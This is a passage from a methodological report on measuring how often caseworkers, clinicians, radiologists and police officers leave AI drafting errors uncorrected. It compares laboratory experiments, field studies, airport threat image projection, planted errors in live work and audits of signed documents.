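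A short experiment may also miss a decline in attention. Research on vigilance suggests that people often miss rare events, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in those studies were looking for signals that appeared only briefly. If someone's attention drifts for two seconds, she can miss such a signal for good. A letter stays on the screen, so a caseworker can reread it if she notices that her attention drifted.

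People don't necessarily perform worse in a long session than in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues' six radiologists read 100 cases in about three hours and missed fewer cancers than the group had missed in the clinic. The office could check whether tiredness matters by randomly assigning caseworkers to get the ten letters at the start or the end of the day.

The prevalence effect, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare, is a more specific reason to expect higher retention at work. It can occur even when errors are only moderately rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people in Wolfe and colleagues' picture experiment missed 16% of targets when a tenth of the pictures contained one, compared with 7% when half did. If editing followed the same pattern, an experiment with errors in half of the letters would badly underestimate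 retention even for software that makes mistakes in one letter in ten.

### Knowing the case and rejecting the draft

Someone who knows the case can catch errors that a stranger can't. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. A doctor who had made the call would know that she hadn't examined anyone, but one who saw only the note in an experiment might find nothing odd about it.

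In Soh and colleagues' study, removing patients' earlier images lowered the agreement between test and clinic to 0.69, and readers' confidence ratings moved further from those they had given in the clinic. The office can give participants the whole case file, but not a caseworker's memory of talking to the claimant. If caseworkers at work usually write to people they have spoken to, the experiment will probably overestimate how often they leave in errors that the conversation would have exposed. If one team interviews claimants and another sends the letters, people who haven't spoken to the claimants are the right participants.

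People at work can often ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the instructions it gave the AI.

An experiment that makes everyone edit every draft includes many drafts that nobody would use at work. In the study of patient messages discussed earlier, drafts that clinicians discarded had more than twice as many errors as the ones they used. Such an experiment could therefore overestimate how many errors reach patients. Its retention rate could be too high or too low, because the errors in the drafts people choose to use may be the subtle ones.

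The New York figures don't show how often staff rejected a draft because it was wrong. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff may not have read the drafts they didn't use. The study measured use and speed (replies went out 6.76% faster), but not errors in the replies that staff sent.

### What field studies of AI drafts leave out

The largest field study here is *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23,960 radiographs (plain X-rays) at a 12-hospital health system. Radiologists reported on half of them with AI drafts, and the same radiologists had reported on the other half before they started using the drafts. The average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had involved AI,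 and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy.

This is good evidence about the finished reports, although the researchers didn't randomly assign the drafts. It doesn't establish what share of the AI's errors radiologists left in, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts. Suppose reports average 0.05 errors both with and without AI, and that with AI, radiologists introduce 0.01 errors per report and leave in 0.04 from the draft. They would be leaving in 40% of the AI's errors if the drafts averaged 0.1 errors each, but 10% if the drafts averaged 0.4.

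Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, which radiologists add to a finished report to correct it, and found 17 for the AI-assisted reports and 16 for the earlier ones. But an addendum appears only if somebody notices the error, and with so few addenda, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about half to twice the earlier rate. The health system keeps every AI draft and every final report. If radiologists reread a random sample of the images and compared their readings with both texts, they could calculate a retention rate without planting any errors.

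Surveys face a different problem, because people can check a draft and still miss errors in it. In the Romanian survey, regular users reported checking an average of 70% of AI outputs line by line. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check and none in the rest. If errors are spread evenly across outputs, they catch 56% of them and leave in 44%. If they choose well and the outputs they check contain 90% of the errors, they leave in only 28%. If the same people checked every line in an experiment, their retention rate would be 20%.

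In the same survey, users who had come across a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who hadn't. Seeing an error may have made them more careful, or careful people may find more errors.

Reports from users include only errors that somebody noticed and bothered to report, so counting them can't show how many others went unnoticed. They can still help the office decide which errors to plant. Murray, Yazdany and Chen (2025) studied safety problems that healthcare providers in a large US hospital system had raised in feedback about an AI scribe. The most significant errors concerned medication and treatment.

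*For the record* cites a result that comes closer to a retention rate. It found that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, and reviewers introduced no new errors, about one in eight of the faulty notes remained faulty. But speech-recognition errors are mostly wrong words, which often stop the surrounding sentence from making sense. An AI scribe that summarises a conversation can leave something out without any such sign, so more than one in eight faulty AI drafts may remain faulty after review.

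Some researchers already have the documents needed to measure error retention at work. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a language model receives an AI-drafted discharge summary, the clinician's final version and the patient's earlier notes, and lists the clinician's edits. Its instructions include a warning that edits can introduce new errors. But the list leaves out errors that the clinician didn't edit. To measure retention, someone has to find the errors in the draft first and then check which remain in the final version.

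### Projecting from the experiment to work

To project from an experiment to ordinary work, the office adds up the expected harm from all kinds of error:

expected harm per document = sum over error types of (natural frequency × retention rate × average harm)

Suppose a clinic uses the error frequencies that Taylor and colleagues found in 356 AI-drafted notes. Its experiment finds that physicians leave 70% of omissions, 20% of hallucinations and 20% of accidental inclusions uncorrected. These rates are invented. An error of severity 4 or 5 counts as five units of harm, and any other error counts as one. The table leaves out bias, which physicians reported in only four notes, and its calculations use unrounded figures.

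| Type of error | Drafts with this error, per 1,000 | Retention rate | Errors left in, per 1,000 | Average harm per error | Total harm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 180 | 70% | 126 | 1.44 | 181 |
| Hallucination | 115 | 20% | 23 | 1.88 | 43 |
| Accidental inclusion | 93 | 20% | 19 | 1.61 | 30 |

The total is 254 units of harm per 1,000 notes. If physicians miss serious and minor errors equally often, about 22 of the remaining errors are serious.

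All of this assumes that retention rates are the same at work as in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues' results offer a rough test of how much that assumption matters. Their radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% at work, so the odds of missing a cancer were 3.1 times as high at work. The comparison uses odds because the miss rate itself rose 2.5 times, and multiplying a retention rate of 70% by 2.5 would give an impossible 175%. The table applies the increase in odds to the clinic's results and also shows what would happen if knowing the patient halved the odds instead.

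| Odds of leaving an error in at work | Retention of omissions | Retention of other errors | Total harm per 1,000 notes | Serious errors left in, per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the experiment | 70% | 20% | 254 | 22 |
| 3.1 times as high | 88% | 44% | 388 | 35 |
| Half as high | 54% | 11% | 180 | 15 |

The clinic can't say with any confidence whether 15 or 35 serious errors per 1,000 notes would get through. But omissions cause more than half of the harm in all three cases, so helping physicians find them looks worthwhile either way. This conclusion could be wrong if moving from the laboratory to work affected some types of error much more than others. If physicians still left in 70% of omissions, they would have to leave in about 50% of the other errors before those did as much harm.

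The frequencies may be even less certain than the retention rates. Fox and colleagues had two AI models try to refute each suspected error in 565 AI-written notes, and found a verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. When the same model reviewed a sample of the suspected errors under two instructions, it upheld 9.3% under the strict one and 79.0% under the lenient one. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. That is more than a threefold difference, while the highest total harm in the table above is just over twice the lowest.

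A broader definition of an error probably adds mostly minor errors, so total harm should rise more slowly than the number of errors. The clinic still has to use the same definition in its audit and its experiment. If the audit counts every slightly imprecise phrase but the experiment plants only wrong diagnoses and doses, multiplying the two results is meaningless.

An average can also mislead when physicians leave in serious and minor errors at different rates. Taylor and colleagues' figures work out to about 25 serious hallucinations per 1,000 drafts. If physicians left in 20% of these, five would remain. But they might leave in 24% of minor hallucinations and only 5% of serious ones, which still averages about 20%. Only about one serious hallucination per 1,000 notes would then remain. The clinic should calculate separate rates for serious and minor errors if it has planted enough of each.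 If physicians at work can reject drafts, it should also take the error frequencies from the drafts they use.

### Measuring the same editors twice

The office could replace the borrowed figure of 3.1 with its own. There is little existing work to draw on. Guo and colleagues note that few studies have compared real AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians finalised. A clinical informatics fellow quoted by The Hospitalist said that no current research had examined the edited notes that end up in patients' records.

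The office has an advantage over the radiology researchers because its old drafts and letters already record what caseworkers did. Auditors could take a random sample of 300 old AI drafts that caseworkers had used, compare them with the case files, and list the natural errors. They shouldn't see the letters that the office sent, since a correction would point them to the error. At 0.3 errors per draft, they would find about 90 errors. Someone else would then check how many of these remained in the letters.

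In an experiment, the same caseworkers would later edit copies of these drafts with names and other identifying details changed. Each would get drafts a colleague had originally handled, so that nobody could remember the right answer. Choosing the errors regardless of whether anyone had corrected them avoids the problem with Soh and colleagues' test sets.

Suppose caseworkers left in 50% of these errors at work and leave in 30% in the experiment. The odds of leaving an error in were then 2.3 times as high at work (1 to 1, compared with 3 to 7). If the retention rate for similar planted errors is 20% in the office's main experiment, applying the same ratio to the odds gives a projected rate at work of about 37%.

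With 90 errors, the margin of error for the work figure alone is at least 10 percentage points either way, so the adjustment would be rough. It would also leave out any errors that the auditors overlooked, and caseworkers may have overlooked the same ones. If the benefit rules have changed since the office sent the letters, participants need the old rules. Because caseworkers would review their colleagues' cases, the adjustment would also include the effect of not knowing the claimant. That is appropriate if the main experiment uses unfamiliar cases too, but the office couldn't tell how much of the gap came from familiarity and how much from hurry, tiredness or rarer errors.

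## Can errors be planted in live work?

The benefits office could skip the laboratory and plant errors in real letters. Caseworkers would then edit under their usual deadlines, for claimants they may have spoken to, so the office would not need to adjust the retention rate for differences between an experiment and real work. But a missed error could hurt someone, which it can't in the laboratory. A claimant could miss her chance to appeal because the office put a wrong deadline in her letter to test its caseworkers. In a hospital or a court, the harm could be much worse.

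Planting errors in live work is acceptable only if the office can reliably stop a missed error from reaching anyone. Airports have planted fake weapons in X-ray images of real baggage for more than two decades, and at least one company offers something similar for police reports.

### Absurd sentences in police reports

Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person report. The officer edits the report and swears that it is true. In October 2026, police departments were still weighing whether to use the software, as Daily Press reported in *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). The City of Boulder, whose police use Draft One, acknowledges that the drafts can contain mistakes and relies on officers to catch them.

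Police departments can set Axon's Draft One to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. In the American Civil Liberties Union paper *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) describes the option as a way to make sure officers read and edit the draft. Axon's chief executive said that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

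An officer who leaves the squirrel in almost certainly didn't read that passage, but one who deletes it has read the passage and may still not have checked any facts. Suppose 10% of officers don't read their drafts, 60% read them without checking anything against the recording, and 30% check properly. If everyone who reads the draft deletes the squirrel, 90% of officers pass the test, and two-thirds of them haven't checked anything.

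More dangerous errors look ordinary. The digital-rights group EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" to show she is listening, which the software could report as agreement or even a confession. The resulting sentence would look normal, so the officer would have to remember the conversation or play the recording to catch the error.

AI systems also produce absurd sentences on their own. In December 2025, a draft police report in Heber City, Utah, claimed that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the body camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department was testing a different product, Code Four, as FOX 13 reported in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. A department that plants absurd sentences needs a record of each one to distinguish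 them from those the software produces.

Draft One keeps few records of this kind. EFF found in 2025 that the software doesn't save its original draft, which disappears when the officer closes the window. An Axon manager said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The activity log shows when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement taking responsibility for it, or changed the settings, but not what the officer edited. If a finished report contains a false statement, the department can't tell from the log whether the software or the officer wrote it.

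Axon can learn somewhat more. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares the draft with the submitted report and summarises the officer's edits. The programme also removes names, dates and addresses, so a summary may not reveal that the officer corrected a wrong address. Even a complete list of edits would leave out the errors that officers missed. In 2025, California legislators considered a bill requiring departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, which would let an auditor compare both with the recording.

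### Fake weapons at airports

Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the US Federal Aviation Administration was then introducing TIP to make screeners more diligent and to record their responses. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

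A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately tells her whether the weapon was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't respond to a fake in time gets a message saying she missed it.

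A missed fake gun can't hurt anyone because there is no gun in the bag, but a false date in a letter can do harm once someone sends it. Immediate feedback removes that danger only if the office also corrects the letter before it goes out.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether TIP measures real performance. It analyses 1.2 million fake items that the system showed to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, aiming to put one in 2.9% of bags. It compares the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation increase in TIP score.

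However, screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fakes. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a screener who catches 90% of the fakes would catch 90% of real threats. Catch rates for planted errors in letters could be misleading in the same way, even if caseworkers come across the errors during ordinary work.

One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers warn that screeners could start looking for signs of fakery instead of weapons. Officers who know about the flying squirrels could similarly skim a draft for something silly, delete it and submit the rest.

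Feedback also changes how people work, which is partly why airports use TIP. People tend to miss rare targets, so airports want screeners to see more threats and hear how they are doing. The share of fakes that screeners caught rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or just more familiar with the stored images.

Any such improvement is a problem for an office that wants to know how caseworkers normally edit. The simplest solution is to plant only one error per caseworker and tell her about it straight afterwards, when the feedback can no longer affect her results. With 60 caseworkers, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The office should also finish the test quickly, since caseworkers who have had their planted error may warn those who haven't.

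### Planting an error and taking it out again

A safe procedure has five steps:

1. **Plant the error.** Someone saves the original draft, changes one statement and records the passage in the case file that proves the new version wrong. A second person checks the change.
2. **Hold the letter.** When the caseworker signs off, the software keeps the letter instead of sending it.
3. **Restore the correct text.** Someone compares the signed letter with both drafts and removes the planted error if it is still there.
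4. **Log the result.** The log should use the same six outcomes as the scoring of a laboratory experiment.
5. **Tell the caseworker.** She sees what the office changed, reads the restored letter and signs it again. Only then does the office send it.

In the third step, replacing the whole letter with the original draft would undo the caseworker's other edits. Replacing only the false statement may not be enough, because if she believed a wrong earnings figure, she may have recalculated the payment from it.

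Nobody else should be able to see the altered draft before the office restores it. In Zhou, Blackley and colleagues' 2018 study of dictated medical notes, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for the physician's signature, and other staff could read them in the meantime. A nurse could therefore act on a planted wrong dose before the physician corrected it. Officers can also copy Draft One's text into a separate records system, where Axon's software could no longer hold it back.

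Safeguards can also fail. EFF reports that, at least three times, a bug let officers bypass Draft One's guardrails against submitting unread drafts. If the benefits office plants 600 errors, caseworkers leave 40% uncorrected, and the hold fails for one letter in 100, an average of two or three claimants would receive a letter with a planted error. The software should therefore block every altered letter until a person releases it, so that a failure delays the letter instead of sending it with the error. The office should also exclude urgent letters from the experiment, since even a successful hold delays them.

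Restoring the text doesn't undo what the editor has read. Stanley points out that information people receive after an event can change their memory of it. An officer who reads a planted detail about a suspect might later remember it as something she saw, and testify to it. Nobody should plant plausible false details in a report of a real incident. Nor should anyone plant them in notes that a physician might act on while still editing them.

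Inventing the whole case is safer. The office could put a fictional claimant, with a complete case file and an AI draft, among a caseworker's real cases, and make sure the finished letter is never sent. Some airports similarly show screeners stored images of entire bags. Buser and colleagues note that staff can check such images for realism in advance, and can include harmless bags to measure false alarms. Evans and colleagues used old mammograms in the same way.

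An invented case takes longer to prepare, and a caseworker may discover the test if she phones the claimant or looks up the claimant's name in another database. Working on the invented case also takes time she could have spent on a real claimant. But a missed error can't give anyone a wrong decision, and the office can include serious errors it could never justify planting in a real letter.

### Consent, discipline and blame

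Planting errors in live work puts much of the risk on claimants, patients or defendants, and the office can hardly ask each of them for permission to put a mistake in their letter. In a laboratory, everyone exposed to the experiment can agree to take part, which is another strong argument for using invented cases.

The office should tell its staff that some drafts over the next few months will contain planted errors, without saying which. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP was monitoring them. Like any warning, such a notice may lower the retention rate. But keeping the test secret could do more harm, because caseworkers who later discover that their employer had been hiding false statements in their work may suspect that every strange sentence was planted.

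Even with a notice, a caseworker might see a natural error, assume it was planted and leave it for somebody else to fix. The instruction should be to correct every error, planted or not. A caseworker who learns that she has caught the planted error also shouldn't assume that the rest of the letter is fine. Buser and colleagues describe the equivalent danger at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake.

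Managers will be tempted to use the results to judge individuals. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see about 100 fakes before her score reached a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. If the score has consequences for her, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 fakes on average, while 0.9 took 481.

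A caseworker who edits ten letters a day would need about 345 working days to meet 100 planted errors at the airport's rate. By the reliability formula given earlier, the airport result implies that two results from the same screener correlate at only about 0.02, a tenth of the value used for caseworkers in this report's examples. If caseworkers are like screeners, a score based on ten errors would have a reliability of about 0.19 instead of 0.71. Caseworkers may differ more from each other than screeners do, because screeners have to pass a certification. Even so, live planting is much better suited to measuring a whole office than individual caseworkers.

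Penalties would also change the behaviour that the office wants to measure. A caseworker who loses pay for missed errors but not for false alarms can protect herself by querying everything. The researchers should therefore withhold individual results from managers, as in the laboratory, and agree with staff beforehand that nobody will face discipline over a planted error.

The office also has to decide who is responsible if a planted error gets out. *For the record*, the review of AI note-taking, warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for an AI system's mistakes. Blaming a caseworker for an error her employer planted would be even less fair. The office should accept responsibility in writing before the test begins and ask a lawyer whether its insurance covers deliberate errors.

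Police departments have a further problem because officers vouch for their reports. EFF quotes a statement that officers in Palm Beach County, Florida, add to reports written with Draft One. It includes "I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report." An officer who missed a planted error would be signing a false statement in good faith. US prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that suggests the defendant may be innocent, and Stanley asks whether this could include the AI's original draft. The same question would apply to a log showing that the officer had signed false statements without noticing.

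### Auditing signed documents

An organisation can avoid all these risks by looking for natural errors in documents that people have already signed. Zhou and colleagues did this with 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016. For each note, speech-recognition software produced a first version, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. Students prepared an accurate transcript of each note by playing the recording repeatedly at different speeds. The researchers then compared all three versions with this transcript, and two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant.

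| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

This is the source of the figures quoted earlier from *For the record*. The improvement took two rounds of checking, and most of it came from the transcriptionists. The notes contained 41 clinically significant errors when they reached the physicians and 21 after the physicians signed them. If the physicians introduced no new errors, they left in about 51% of the 41, with a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points.

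The physicians may have been no worse at checking than the transcriptionists, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors. But drafts from an AI scribe usually go straight to the clinician, so the 7.8% is a poor guide to how many would still contain errors after review.

Some of the physicians apparently hadn't read their notes closely. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with question marks and a blank, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are visible to anyone who reads the note, and they were there without anyone planting them.

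An audit like this measures natural errors under real stakes, and it can't change how people edit because they have already finished. It also raises fewer consent problems. The ethics boards at both health organisations waived informed consent for the study. Its main disadvantage is the work of checking whole documents against their sources when good drafts contain few serious errors.

Auditors miss errors too. Two of Zhou and colleagues' annotators both checked a subset of the notes, and each missed, on average, about 22% of the errors the other found. If they missed errors independently, about 5% of all errors would have escaped both. The true share is probably higher, because an error that one person overlooks is often hard for another to see.

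A police department using Draft One usually has the recording and the final report but not the draft. It could therefore count the errors in its reports, but it couldn't calculate a retention rate.

### Having a second person write the document

Another approach is to have a second professional write the same document without seeing the AI draft or the edited version. A third person then compares the edited version with the second professional's document and decides which is right wherever they differ.

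Suppose the office does this for 200 letters with five required points each, or 1,000 points in total. The edited letters are wrong on 40 points and the second caseworker's letters on 60. If the two make mistakes independently, both will be wrong on only two or three points. The third person can find nearly all the errors in the edited letters by looking at about 95 disagreements instead of checking all 1,000 points. This is especially useful for omissions, because the second letter may well include something the AI draft left out.

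If a payslip is hard to read, both caseworkers may misread it in the same way, so their mistakes won't be fully independent. The third person also can't assume the second letter is right. And the office has to pay for every letter in the sample twice before anyone compares them.

An easier version may be possible for police reports. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account of what happened, which software could transcribe and lightly tidy up. If an officer did this before she saw an AI draft, the recording would show what she remembered without the draft's influence. A reviewer could then compare it with the report she signed. Anything she had misunderstood at the scene would probably be wrong in both, so the reviewer would still need the body-camera footage.

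An office that keeps its drafts should audit them first, because it needs to know which errors the software makes on its own, whatever it does next. If the audit finds too few serious errors to calculate a useful retention rate, the office can add invented cases to the caseworkers' normal work.
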